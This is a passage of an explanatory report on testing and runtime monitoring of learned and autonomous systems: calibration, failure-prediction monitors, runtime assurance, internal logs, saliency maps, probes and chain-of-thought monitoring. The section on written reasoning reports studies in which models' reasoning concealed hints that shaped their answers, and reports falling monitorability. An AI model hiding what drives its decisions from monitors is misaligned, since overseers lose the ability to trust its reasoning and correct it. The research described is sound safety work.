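A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help identify wrong answers. If a model is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Calibration error also averages over conditions, so a model that is overconfident at night and underconfident by day may look well calibrated overall.

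Testers measure calibration on data they already have, so it may not hold when the data shifts in operation. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened the test images for a small image classifier in steps, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The classifier would have stayed calibrated only if its average confidence had fallen just as far, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure that. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues compared many methods for estimating uncertainty in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) and found that calibration generally got worse as the shift increased, and that good calibration on ordinary test data did not guarantee good calibration on shifted data. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked best under shift. Adversarial attacks can also make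 a network give a wrong answer with high confidence.

### Disagreement between models or sensors

Pei and colleagues used disagreement between networks to find errors during testing, and operators can use it to flag possible errors in service. This works to the extent that the networks make different mistakes.

Suppose two classifiers each get ten images wrong out of 100. If they never get the same image wrong, they disagree on 20 images, which include every mistake. If they give the same wrong answer on eight images, they disagree on only four. Flagging disagreements then catches two of each classifier's ten mistakes, a sensitivity of 20%. Models trained on the same data are likely to make the same mistakes.

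Comparing different kinds of sensor reduces this risk. If a car's radar detects something 30 metres ahead and its camera system detects nothing there, one of them is wrong. The system can't tell which from the disagreement alone, and stopping for every stray radar echo would be dangerous too. Both sensors may also miss the same object.

A monitor can check whether a single model's outputs are consistent with one another. A detector that reports a pedestrian in one video frame, nothing in the next and a pedestrian again in the third has almost certainly made an error. The check cannot catch a detector that misses the pedestrian in all three frames, because those outputs are consistent.

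### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Learned models tend to do well on inputs like their training data, so many monitors try to detect inputs that differ from it. One method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained only on images of sunny roads rebuilds sunny roads well and snowy ones badly. The reconstruction error, usually the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, therefore measures how unusual an image is.

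Guérin and colleagues argue that monitors should detect wrong outputs rather than unfamiliar inputs, because operators want to reject wrong outputs, and a model can be right about an unfamiliar input or wrong about a familiar one. To illustrate this with their brightness figures, suppose that a monitor perfectly identifies the brightened images in a set of 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 moderately brightened ones.

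| | Ordinary images (accepted) | Brightened images (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 937 | 804 |
| Wrong answers | 63 | 196 |

The monitor catches 196 of the 259 wrong answers (a sensitivity of 76%) but also rejects 804 of the 1,741 correct ones (a false-alarm rate of 46%). The likelihood ratio is only 1.6, even though the monitor made no mistakes on its own task. At the strongest brightness, where most answers are wrong, the ratio rises to about 3.

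It is also unclear when an image counts as unfamiliar. At the moderate setting, the classifier still gets four out of five images right, so a tester could reasonably label images at that setting as familiar or unfamiliar.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unusual images, using 27 sets of such images and two networks. Some sets contained objects that the network had no label for, so every answer about them was wrong and the detector never rejected a correct one. Even with these sets, in most cases the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the missed errors were on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unusual images were blurred, brightened or maliciously altered. The team also compared six real monitors and got different rankings depending on whether it scored them on detecting unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs.

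They recommend judging monitors by the errors they detect, and building them only from training examples that the network gets right. In their tests, building one monitor this way raised its average sensitivity from 75% to 77% and left the share of correct flags at 68%.

### Three monitors on a runway approach

Landing an aircraft by camera is a harder case. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a detector to find the runway in synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. It made an error on 20% of them. They added three monitors:

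- An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles lie within the approach for which the designers intended the detector.
- An unfamiliar-input monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied it is) and amount of edges, and rejects it if any of these is extreme by the standards of the training images.
- A model monitor checks whether values from inside the network resemble those that accompanied correct detections in training.

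Dario and colleagues report results as shares of all images. Dividing these by the shares of wrong and right outputs gives the rates below.

| Monitor | Errors rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 1.1 |
| Unfamiliar input | 20% | 19% | 1.1 |
| Model | 20% | 8% | 2.4 |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 1.2 |

Together, the three monitors reject about half of the errors. Dario and colleagues point out that this combined gain is nearly the sum of the monitors' individual gains, which they take as a sign that the monitors complement one another. But the combined system rejects 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would remove about 41% of the errors. On these images, the operating-conditions and unfamiliar-input monitors did barely better than chance.

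The team then corrupted the images. With mild noise, the unfamiliar-input monitor rejected almost every image, although the detector was still right about 68% of them. With moderate frosted-glass blur, the detector was wrong on 39% of images, but the monitor rejected only 16% of these errors and 22% of the correct outputs. The detector was therefore slightly less likely to be wrong on images the monitor rejected. This blur probably changes the four measured properties too little to trigger the monitor.

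Dario and colleagues defend some of the unnecessary rejections as a precaution, since heavily corrupted images should be rare in service, but they still conclude that the monitors reject too many good outputs for safety-critical use. The operating-conditions monitor is justified separately because engineers can verify its simple rules and the designers never promised that the detector would work outside the conditions those rules set.

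### Predicting that a car will leave the road

A monitor on a moving vehicle has to raise its flag early enough for someone to act. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) tested whether reconstruction error can do this. Its tool, SelfOracle, works in four steps:

1. An autoencoder learns to rebuild camera images from normal driving.
2. The tool fits a bell-like curve with a long right tail, called a gamma distribution, to the reconstruction errors from those images.
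3. The tester chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, say 5%, and the tool sets the threshold that only 5% of the fitted curve exceeds.
4. On the road, the tool averages the error over recent images, so that one odd frame does not trigger it, and raises an alarm when the average passes the threshold.

Three steering networks drove on three simulated tracks in normal conditions and in darkness, rain, snow and fog that came and went over a minute. The researchers divided the drives into three-second windows. An alarm counted as correct if it came in a window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. At its top speed of 30 mph, the car covers over 50 metres in four seconds. The table compares two types of autoencoder with DeepRoad, an earlier method that compares image features with those of training images.

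| Method | Target false-alarm rate | Failures flagged | False alarms, unusual conditions | False alarms, normal conditions | Likelihood ratio in unusual conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 5% | 77% | 12% | 4.6% | 6.5 |
| Variational autoencoder | 1% | 56% | 5% | 0.2% | 11 |
| Simple autoencoder | 5% | 72% | 11% | 5.2% | 6.8 |
| Simple autoencoder | 1% | 60% | 5% | 0.2% | 11 |
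| DeepRoad | 5% | 33% | 10% | 5.4% | 3.4 |
| DeepRoad | 1% | 21% | 6% | 4.0% | 3.3 |

This is much better than the runway monitors' results. The false-alarm rate was close to its target in normal conditions but more than doubled in bad weather, when operators would most need the alarm. At the 5% setting, the variational autoencoder raised 1,027 false alarms in about 17 hours of driving in unusual conditions, about one a minute. Only 28% of its alarms came before a failure.

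The warning time is also uncertain. Performance barely fell when the researchers required six seconds' notice instead of four, but they suggest caution because the bad weather built up gradually and the images were already unusual long before anything went wrong. An alarm may therefore have reflected the fog more than the approaching failure. A stricter test would compare windows that end in a crash with equally foggy ones that don't. The failures also came mostly from conditions missing from the networks' training data, so the experiment shows little about mistakes on a clear day.

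### Later failure predictors

Reconstruction error depends only on the camera image, not on what the car is about to do. Xiong and colleagues trained a risk monitor for four driving networks to predict directly which plans end in collisions. At a setting that caught half of the collisions in recorded drives, between 47% and 63% of its flags were correct. In a simulator that stages dangerous encounters, the figure for one of these networks was 95%. Most of the difference arises because collisions made up about half of the simulated samples, a far larger share than in the recordings. The monitor was roughly 10 to 23 times as likely to flag a plan that ended in a collision as one that didn't in the recordings, and 19 times as likely in the simulator.

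Xiong and colleagues also connected the monitor to the brakes. When the car stopped on an alarm, the share of simulated encounters that ended in a collision fell from 64% to 24%. This is stronger evidence than a detection rate because it shows that the alarms came early enough to help. But the scenarios were all designed to be dangerous, so the result does not show how often the car would stop unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

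A monitor can also check outputs against written rules. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports that such a monitor caught 29 of 31 silent failures and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. The paper estimates that the false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%. However, the failures came from challenging scenarios and the false-alarm rate from normal ones. This can be misleading because false-alarm rates can depend heavily on conditions, as SelfOracle's did on the weather. *Taming Silent Failures* attributes one missed failure to a gap in the specification rather than to the monitor, but the vehicle would still have received no warning.

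*RESCUE* (2026) tested whether acting on a monitor's alarm is worthwhile for robot arms run by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One monitor's developers had set it for a 5% false-alarm rate, but its rate in the test was 26.5%. Another, which samples the model's planned movements repeatedly and measures how much they disagree, had a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, but the losses from stopping the robot on its alarms still exceeded the gains. In over half of the episodes where the researchers could compare the time of the alarm with the last point at which the robot could have recovered, every monitor raised its alarm too late.

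An ordinary detection score counts those late alarms as successes. On the *RESCUE* data, a monitor could also score well just by flagging runs that had gone on for a long time, because all 262 failures were runs that hit the limit of 220 steps.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor for the same kind of robot that keeps adjusting its threshold during operation. Its false alarm rate was 8% to 9% across the simulated tasks, but 19% to 37% when several conditions changed at once. In one group of tasks, it raised an alarm on 48% of failing runs before the fastest successful run would have finished, compared with 39% for a version that stopped adjusting. The paper notes that such an alarm may still come after the failure has become irreversible.

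When the monitor updated its threshold only after successful runs, it flagged 94% of failures, with 8.2% false alarms. When it updated after every run, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but it flagged only 29% of failures, presumably because the high scores of failing runs had raised the threshold. Updating only after successful runs requires someone to establish whether each run succeeded. That is easy when a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, but a lender may have to wait years to learn whether a loan is repaid.

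### What teams record

Leest and colleagues spoke to 37 people in seven sessions at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. The table shows the number of sessions in which participants mentioned each kind of record.

| What teams record | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Distribution of the model's predictions | 6 of 7 |
| Statistics on the inputs sent to the model, such as missing values | 5 of 7 |
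| Actions taken on the predictions, such as blocked payments | 4 of 7 |
| Outcomes, such as sales or prevented losses | 4 of 7 |
| Response time, throughput and similar health signals | 3 of 7 |
| Rules about plausible values, such as an age from 18 to 100 | 2 of 7 |

Teams rely most on monitoring predictions because nearly any earlier problem, from a corrupted table to a change in customers, eventually alters them. This also makes alerts hard to interpret, since each could have many causes. A team that records predictions but not the data at each earlier stage has to search for the cause by hand. One team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a change in the settings for its source data. The settings already had version numbers, but nobody had linked these to the alerts.

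Adding more measurements also produces more false alarms. If a team runs a daily drift test on each of 500 inputs, and each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, it will get about five false alerts a day. One team reduced false alerts by reacting only when several signals changed together, such as more missing values in an input and a shift in predictions. If those two signals were independent when nothing was wrong, and each had a 1% false-alarm rate, both would raise a false alarm together about once in 10,000 checks. However, requiring both signals misses any fault that affects only one of them.

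Metrics also rise and fall for harmless reasons. A sales campaign or a public holiday can shift a model's inputs as much as a fault does, and the monitoring software has no record of the holiday. Teams therefore ask business analysts what caused the change. Some compare countries or customer groups, since a national holiday should affect one country while a broken data feed may affect them all. Many depend on colleagues to notice odd outputs and complain. Automatic retraining can make things worse. One team's model adapted to a temporary event, and its performance fell afterward.

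Participants gave these accounts from memory in a discussion, and the researchers did not check them against dashboards or alert logs. Reviews of published work are consistent with them, though. Naveed and colleagues found in 2026 that software does much of the observing and alerting, but people still do much of the configuration, investigation and response. None of the 94 sources they reviewed covers a whole system from incoming data to business results.

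There is also little evidence about which monitoring methods work in service. Of the 78 sources that present a method or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or in controlled conditions, and only 9 report tests in live operation. Most detection rates in this field therefore come from settings where someone already knew the right answers.

### Limits that apply to any decision software

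Runtime assurance avoids much of this by using a monitor that checks whether the vehicle is about to break a physical limit, such as a minimum altitude or distance. This is easier than judging whether a decision is right. If the vehicle is about to break a limit, the monitor switches control to a simple backup. The monitor needs only the vehicle's state and a model of how the backup would move it, so the software that makes the decisions can be hand-written, learned or completely opaque.

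The monitor must act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a drone must never go below 50 metres, its backup takes half a second to respond, and it can then reduce the rate of descent by 5 m/s every second. The height at which the backup must take over is:

takeover height = lowest safe height + descent speed × delay + descent speed² ÷ (2 × upward acceleration)

| Descent speed | Height lost during the delay | Height lost while levelling out | Takeover height |
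|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 55 m |
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 10 m | 65 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 40 m | 100 m |

If the altimeter is accurate and the backup performs as expected, the drone stays above 50 metres whatever its main software does. Engineers can test those two assumptions with conventional methods for sensors and simple controllers, and they don't have to repeat the safety argument each time someone retrains the network.

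The boundary is harder to draw when the assumptions are uncertain. A gust or a heavy load may weaken the climb, so designers add a margin. If the margin is too wide, the backup keeps interrupting safe flights, and a drone that has to inspect something at 60 metres may never reach that height. Limits can also conflict, since climbing away from the ground may bring the drone too close to an aircraft above it. For a truck, the obvious backup is to stop, but stopping on a level crossing is dangerous.

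The monitor also has to measure the quantity it is meant to keep within safe limits. Dario and colleagues describe traditional safety monitors as effective when engineers can measure the state of the system and its surroundings and define the hazards in advance. Satellite positioning and an altimeter can measure a drone's height without a neural network. Measuring the distance to a pedestrian, however, usually requires a learned detector to interpret data from cameras or other sensors, and complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to such networks. If the monitor uses the same detections as the driving software, it will miss the same pedestrians. A separate laser scanner that only measures the distance to the nearest solid object would avoid part of this problem, but it would also react to harmless objects such as a drifting plastic bag.

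A vehicle can also stay within every physical limit and still fail its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) simulated planners with faults that made a vehicle skip a required checkpoint or use up its time while driving safely. Without a monitor, 44% of missions succeeded. With a monitor that checked only the vehicle's safety limits, 48% succeeded, a difference well within the margin of error. That monitor detected none of the mission faults. The paper proposes a monitor that predicts whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints and goal within the remaining budget, and rejects commands that would make this impossible. It reports that this consistently improved mission success.

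The method works for checkpoints and deadlines because designers can state them as places and times before the mission starts. A rule such as "fire only at enemy vehicles" is as easy to write, but to enforce it the monitor would have to recognise an enemy vehicle, which is the decision the operators wanted to check.

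## What do signals from inside the system add?

A monitor can stop a vehicle at a physical limit without information about why it reached that limit. To find out how the software recognised an enemy vehicle or chose a road, testers must either infer this from its behaviour or record the processing between the sensors and the wheels.

### A log of perception, reasoning and planning

Cognitive instrumentation means recording a system's perception, internal state and choices, as well as its outward behaviour. The Department of Defense describes it as an emerging solution in its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems. Engineers build recording tools into the system, and these capture sensor readings, the system's internal picture of its surroundings and the path to each decision, both in tests and in service. For a vehicle with separate software for each stage, the log might contain:

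- for perception, the raw sensor readings and the objects that the software inferred from them
- for reasoning, the world model, which is the store of information that the software consults about its surroundings and itself
- for planning, the routes or actions that the software considered, the score it gave each one, and its choice.

The main purpose is diagnosis. According to the department, such a log lets testers distinguish coding errors, inadequate algorithms, insufficient training data, and sensor or hardware problems. Each needs a different repair.

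### One wrong turn

A hypothetical supply robot is taking parts to a workshop. At a junction, the left-hand road is 200 metres long and the right-hand road is 600 metres. The robot turns right and arrives late. Its motors, battery and steering are normal, and its recorded path would be the same whether it had misread the map, detected an obstacle or been ordered to avoid the left-hand road. The testers therefore compare each log entry with an independent record.

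| Stage | Log entry | Independent record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Laser reflection 12 m away, on the left | A second scanner also measures 12 m | Correct |
| Perception | Wall | Video shows steam from a vent | Wrong |
| World model | Left-hand road blocked | Road open | Wrong, because of the label |
| Planning | Only the right-hand route is possible | | Correct if the left is blocked |
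| Action | Turn right | Wheels turned right | As planned |

The first wrong entry is the label "wall". The testers can check whether it caused the wrong turn by replacing it with "steam" and running the later stages again. If the robot now turns left, the label was the cause. If it still turns right, there is a second fault that the first one had hidden.

The testers still need to find out why the software applied the wrong label.

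| Possible cause | What the testers would find |
|---|---|
| Coding error | The network's output was "steam", but a later line of code stored it as "wall" |
| Insufficient training data | The network had seen almost no steam, and retraining it with more examples fixes the error |
| Inadequate algorithm | More examples do not help, perhaps because the network examines one scan at a time and steam differs from a wall only in how it moves |

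The log alone can reveal the coding error, but telling the other two apart takes an experiment. In another IDA study, *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) warn that this is especially difficult for rare events. Developers who have only a few pictures of steam may use each one many times in training. The network can then learn the peculiarities of those pictures, and test sets drawn from them will not show the problem.

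Sparrow and colleagues also distinguish an incorrect world model from an incomplete one. If a robot's world model can mark a patch of road only as "free" or "blocked", it cannot represent something visible that the robot can drive through, and even perfect perception might not help. Their own example is a car that measures how well its wheels grip but stores nothing about temperature or recent weather, so it might brake poorly on ice. Such a gap is worth discovering early, because closing it may require new sensors.

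Some faults cannot be fixed without causing other errors. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a radar that detects movement. If it misses fast vehicles, the implementation is faulty and engineers should be able to fix it. A more sensitive setting detects more slow vehicles but also raises more false alarms from objects moving in the wind. A stationary vehicle may be indistinguishable from its background. The robot's designers could face a similar trade-off, since a robot that drives through doubtful obstacles will get past the steam but may hit a wall.

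### A crash that needed a log

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Sparrow and colleagues wrote before investigators had published their findings, so they could only list possible causes. The software might have mistaken her for a harmless object, misjudged her position, predicted that she would be out of the way in time, or left the response to the safety driver.

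The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's recorded data to reconstruct how it hit a pedestrian. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 100 metres away. But the software kept changing her label between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and each time it did, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Its designers also had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

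Perception, prediction and specification all contributed to the crash, so it does not fit neatly into any one category. A record of the car's speed and braking would have shown only that the car responded too late.

### What the log leaves out

The Department of Defense acknowledges that cognitive instrumentation adds complexity and cost and can produce an overwhelming amount of data. It also says that the log may not make AI components understandable, so testers may need other methods to explain them. Tools are scarce, and the guidebook refers readers to research on explainable AI, the study of how to explain a model's workings in terms people can follow. The guidebook cites no trial in which testers diagnosed faults better with such a log than without one.

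Logs are also usually harder to check than the supply robot's, which was easy to read because it contained words such as "wall". Sparrow and colleagues point out that a machine's world model is usually nothing like a person's, so testers have to translate it before they can compare it with ground truth. Testers must also decide which errors matter. A half-metre error in the position of a distant tree may not affect a robot's route, but it matters if the robot has to park beside the tree.

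### From one decision to a decision model

Testers can use a log to explain a decision the system has already made. To predict what the system will do in other situations, they need a decision model, a tested account of what information drives the system's choices and how. Porter and colleagues propose a process for building one, called OVVA (obtain, verify, validate and accredit).

Testers first obtain a candidate model. If the software consists of written rules, they can read the rules, although a large set may still be hard to follow. For a neural network, they vary the inputs systematically and record how the outputs change. This takes a lot of realistic data, which recordings can't fully provide. For example, a drone unsure what it has found might fly around for a better view, but a recording contains only the views the original camera captured.

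The second step is a quick evaluation, to avoid spending money on a system that is bound to fail. A decision model can accurately describe a bad way to decide. Porter and colleagues mention game-playing programs whose strategies, once researchers had uncovered them, obviously would not work outside the training games. Experts can often reject such a system by inspection or with a crude simulation, because showing that a system will fail takes much less evidence than showing that it meets a high standard.

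The testers then predict behaviour from the model and look for cases that refute it. In the cliff-road example, the self-driving car's testers might have considered two models before the accident. In the first, the car finds the edge of the road by detecting a change of surface, and in the second, by detecting a rise in the ground. The table gives invented probabilities that the car stays on the road under each model.

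| Test site | If it looks for a change of surface | If it looks for a rise | Likelihood ratio if it stays on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt, then a kerb and grass | 99% | 99% | 1 |
| Asphalt, then level grass | 95% | 10% | 9.5 |
| Asphalt, then a kerb and more asphalt | 10% | 95% | 0.11 |

The likelihood ratio compares the two models, and a value above 1 favours the change-of-surface model. Good drives at the first site, even a hundred of them, would provide no evidence about which model is right. One good drive at the second site, which is much safer than a cliff, would turn even odds into 9.5 to 1. If the car stays on the road at both the second and third sites, neither model explains its behaviour well, and the testers need a new model, perhaps one in which the car uses both cues.

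Porter and colleagues therefore recommend choosing tests for how well they distinguish between competing models. They expect testers to work in several rounds, using simulation to cover many situations and live tests to check both the decision model and the simulator. An unexpected result counts against the model only if nothing else, such as a broken sensor, explains it, so testers need the log for this too. The tests should produce an estimate of how well the model predicts behaviour in each set of conditions, since it may be reliable in daylight but not in snow.

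The process is a proposal, and some of its statistical methods were unfinished in 2020. For example, Porter and colleagues had not settled how to screen categorical factors, such as terrain type, when testers choose each test based on earlier results.

### Modules and end-to-end networks

In a modular system, separate components pass results to one another. Porter and colleagues sketch a vision system in which one network turns pixels into edges, the next turns edges into corners, and later ones assemble shapes and recognise objects. Each network may be opaque, but its inputs and outputs have known meanings, so testers can feed artificial edges to the second network and check whether it finds the right corners.

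A system built from reliable modules can still be unreliable. Suppose five modules run in sequence, each is right 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and any error spoils the result. The chain is then right only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the time. Porter and colleagues therefore recommend testing each module separately, then testing longer and longer chains, starting from both ends. This can reveal errors that build up along the chain or that arise only when modules interact.

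An end-to-end network may have no such intermediate results. Nvidia's PilotNet turns camera images directly into steering commands, and Tate notes that it keeps no internal representation of the terrain. Porter and colleagues say it is unclear what to record from such a network beyond the first input and the last output.

Some end-to-end networks produce intermediate results, such as predictions of where other road users will go, but they may not rely on them. If a modular planner receives only a list of objects, testers know that its decisions depend on that list. An end-to-end network could output a correct list while basing its steering on something else in the image.

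Porter and colleagues observe that software made entirely of explicit rules, though readable, is hard to optimise and usually performs worse than learned software. They compromise by using learned networks inside modules whose inputs and outputs people can interpret.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which parts of an input had the most influence on a network's output. One simple version measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly:

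saliency of pixel *i* = |∂(output) ÷ ∂(pixel *i*)|

Bright areas on the map mark the pixels with the greatest effect. Tate describes a similar map, calculated differently, which shows that PilotNet hardly responds to the road surface but does respond to features that mark areas outside the road. This could help in building a decision model, because it suggests testing the car where those features are missing.

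Bojarski and colleagues, who made the map, tested it in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017). They moved only the highlighted objects sideways in the image. The steering changed almost as much as when they moved the whole image, and much less when they moved only the background. This is good evidence that the highlighted areas influenced the steering.

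The map still shows only where the influence came from. If the kerb is bright, the car could be responding to a change of surface or to a rise in the ground, so testers cannot tell from the map whether it would drive off a cliff.

Small changes can also be misleading. Suppose a braking network adds the evidence from two cameras but limits its output to 1:

braking = the smaller of 1 and (camera A + camera B)

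If both cameras give a value of 1, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. Slightly changing either value does not affect the output, so both cameras have a saliency of zero, even though the car would not brake if both signals disappeared.

A more basic problem is that some maps depend little on what the network's higher layers, those nearest the output, have learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with those layers. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the higher layers became random. They looked convincing partly because they traced the edges of objects, which an edge detector can do without a trained network.

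Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change when the weights were randomized. Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient, since a map can depend on the network's weights and still misrepresent how the network made its decision.

### Probes

A probe is a small model that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations, the numbers that its neurons produce. To make one, researchers leave the network unchanged, run labelled examples through it, record the activations and train the probe to predict the labels. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

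probability = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of learned weights and *b* is a learned constant. The dot means that each activation is multiplied by its weight and the results are added. The function σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a probe for water on the road uses two activations, with *h* = (1.5, 0.5), *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives an 82% probability of water. If the probe is also accurate on new images, the activations contain information about water.

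The network may not use that information. A camera image contains many details that don't affect driving, and traces of them can survive through several layers. To find out whether the network relies on the property, researchers can alter the activations and see whether its behaviour changes. The smallest change that brings the probe's total to zero, and its probability to 50%, is

new *h* = *h* − [(*w* · *h* + *b*) ÷ (*w* · *w*)] × *w*

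Here, *w* · *w* is 5, so the researchers subtract 0.3 × (2, −1) and get new activations of (0.9, 0.8). The table shows the effect on two hypothetical networks that have the same activations but use them differently.

| Network | Braking command before | Braking command after |
|---|---|---|
| A: braking = *h*₁ + 2*h*₂ | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B: braking = *h*₁ − *h*₂ | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The probe works equally well on both networks, but only B's braking depends on what the probe measures. Network A uses both activations, but the change does not affect the combination it uses.

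Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied this kind of test to a language model in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). They removed grammatical information from its activations and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy at reading a property did not correlate with how much the model's predictions depended on that property.

Interventions can mislead as well. If the network holds a second copy of the information, erasing one copy may change nothing. If the altered activations are unlike any the network normally produces, its behaviour may change for that reason alone. Researchers can check for the second problem by making an equally large change in a random direction. If that affects the braking just as much, the experiment has not shown that the property matters.

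### Written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps are much easier to read than activations, and testers can search them for signs of mistakes or cheating. But the steps may leave out what determined the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When the hint led a model to change its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time.

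Claude's reasoning therefore had a sensitivity of 25% as a signal of reliance on a hint. In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 40 of which depend on a hint, the reasoning would mention the hint for ten of those 40. If the model never claims to have used a hint that it ignored, a mention proves that the answer depends on the hint. But 30 of the other 90 answers also depend on a hint, so finding no mention lowers the probability of reliance only from 40% to 33%.

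Simple hints may be an unusually hard case, because a model can follow one without writing anything down. METR tested more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When models had to work through a hint in writing to use it, their reasoning almost always showed that they had used it. Written reasoning is therefore likely to be more informative about long calculations and plans than about quick judgements.

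Monitorability is a broader measure of how well an observer can identify aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that most leading models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable, and that monitors that could read a model's reasoning did better than those that saw only its actions. A signal can therefore help catch bad behaviour even if it doesn't fully explain that behaviour.

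These results may not hold for newer models. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than its previous models', according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Pachocki (2026) expects the decline to continue as models become more capable, although the evidence in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* comes from indirect measures that the study describes as imperfect. Testers who rely on written reasoning will have to measure its sensitivity again for each new model.

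### Do testers need to look inside?

Sparrow and colleagues think mission results and tests of outward behaviour are not enough to establish whether an autonomous system's decisions are dependable. Tate's argument that a system should behave correctly for the right reasons leads to the same conclusion. Porter and colleagues say that without a decision model, testers would have to either try every situation, which is impossible, or accept an unknown risk.

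However, testers can learn why a system behaves as it does without seeing inside it. If a vehicle stops for a red advertisement, they learn something about how it recognises stop signs, and the level grass verge made it possible to distinguish two explanations of road-following without access to the software. Porter and colleagues' own method for neural networks begins with inputs and outputs. But it is hard to know what to vary. Testers who have never thought about the height of the roadside will not look for a level verge, whereas a log or a saliency map might give them the idea.

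The opposing view is that testers must also validate the internal signals. Logs have to be checked against ground truth, saliency maas have to be shown to depend on what the network has learned, and probes have to be tested by intervention. Written reasoning may omit the fact that determined the decision. A wrong explanation could do more harm than none, because testers would use it to predict behaviour in situations they had decided not to test. Runtime assurance avoids this problem where enforcing a physical limit is enough.

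An internal signal needs more validation if testers use it to explain behaviour than if they use it only as an alarm. They can measure an alarm's sensitivity and false-alarm rate like those of any other signal, whether or not it explains anything. Xiong and colleagues' collision monitor, which uses the planners' internal signals, is such an alarm. To claim that a signal explains why a system acts, testers also have to change the supposed reason and show that the behaviour changes as predicted.

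Retraining can invalidate either kind of evidence. The neurons that carried information about water in one version of a network may carry something else in the next, so a probe fitted to the old version could give confident but meaningless readings. Testers have to refit the probe and repeat the intervention after each retraining, even if the car appears to drive exactly as before.

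## How do testers decide which signals to record?

A delivery robot or a military drone can record thousands of quantities, from motor current to the activity of single neurons in its neural network. Each takes money to record, space to store and time to check, and most have little to do with failure. Testers also have to choose before the trial starts, because they cannot recover a signal they didn't log.

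A workable procedure has six steps:

1. State the claim that the tests have to support.
2. Work back from the claim to the evidence, the measurements and the instruments.
3. Analyse the hazards to find which wrong decisions could defeat the claim, and what would reveal each one.
4. List candidate signals and score them on runs with known outcomes.
5. Check the best candidates in conditions that played no part in choosing them.
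6. Repeat the check after every software update.

The first two steps follow Tate's briefing, and the third uses a method that the Department of Defense recommends in its guidebook on autonomous systems. The last three apply the same arithmetic as the gearbox alarm.

### Working back from the claim

Tate starts with what would make an assurance case convincing, then works back through the arguments it needs, the evidence for those arguments, the measurements that supply the evidence and the instruments that take the measurements. Testers who start instead with what the vehicle's existing sensors can measure may collect data that doesn't support any particular argument.

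A company that wants to deliver parcels with small pavement robots might require that "the robot is safe", but this is too vague to test. Middleton (2021), in *Best Practice for Effective Requirements and Measures for Autonomous Defense Systems*, asks that a requirement be verifiable and state the conditions in which it applies. In his example, a system must detect 95% of expected threats. This wording is acceptable as a broad statement of need if another document defines the threats, but a contract specification should list them exactly.

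The table follows one precise claim about the robot back to the instruments.

| Link | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Claim | On dry pavements in daylight, the robot stops at least half a metre short of anyone standing in its path |
| Argument | It will do so if it detects the person from at least two metres away and then brakes promptly |
| Evidence | How often it detects people in time, and how quickly it brakes |
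| Measurements | True distance to each person, the moment the person enters the robot's object list, the moment the brakes engage |
| Instruments | A separate laser scanner, a log of the object list, a brake sensor and a shared clock |

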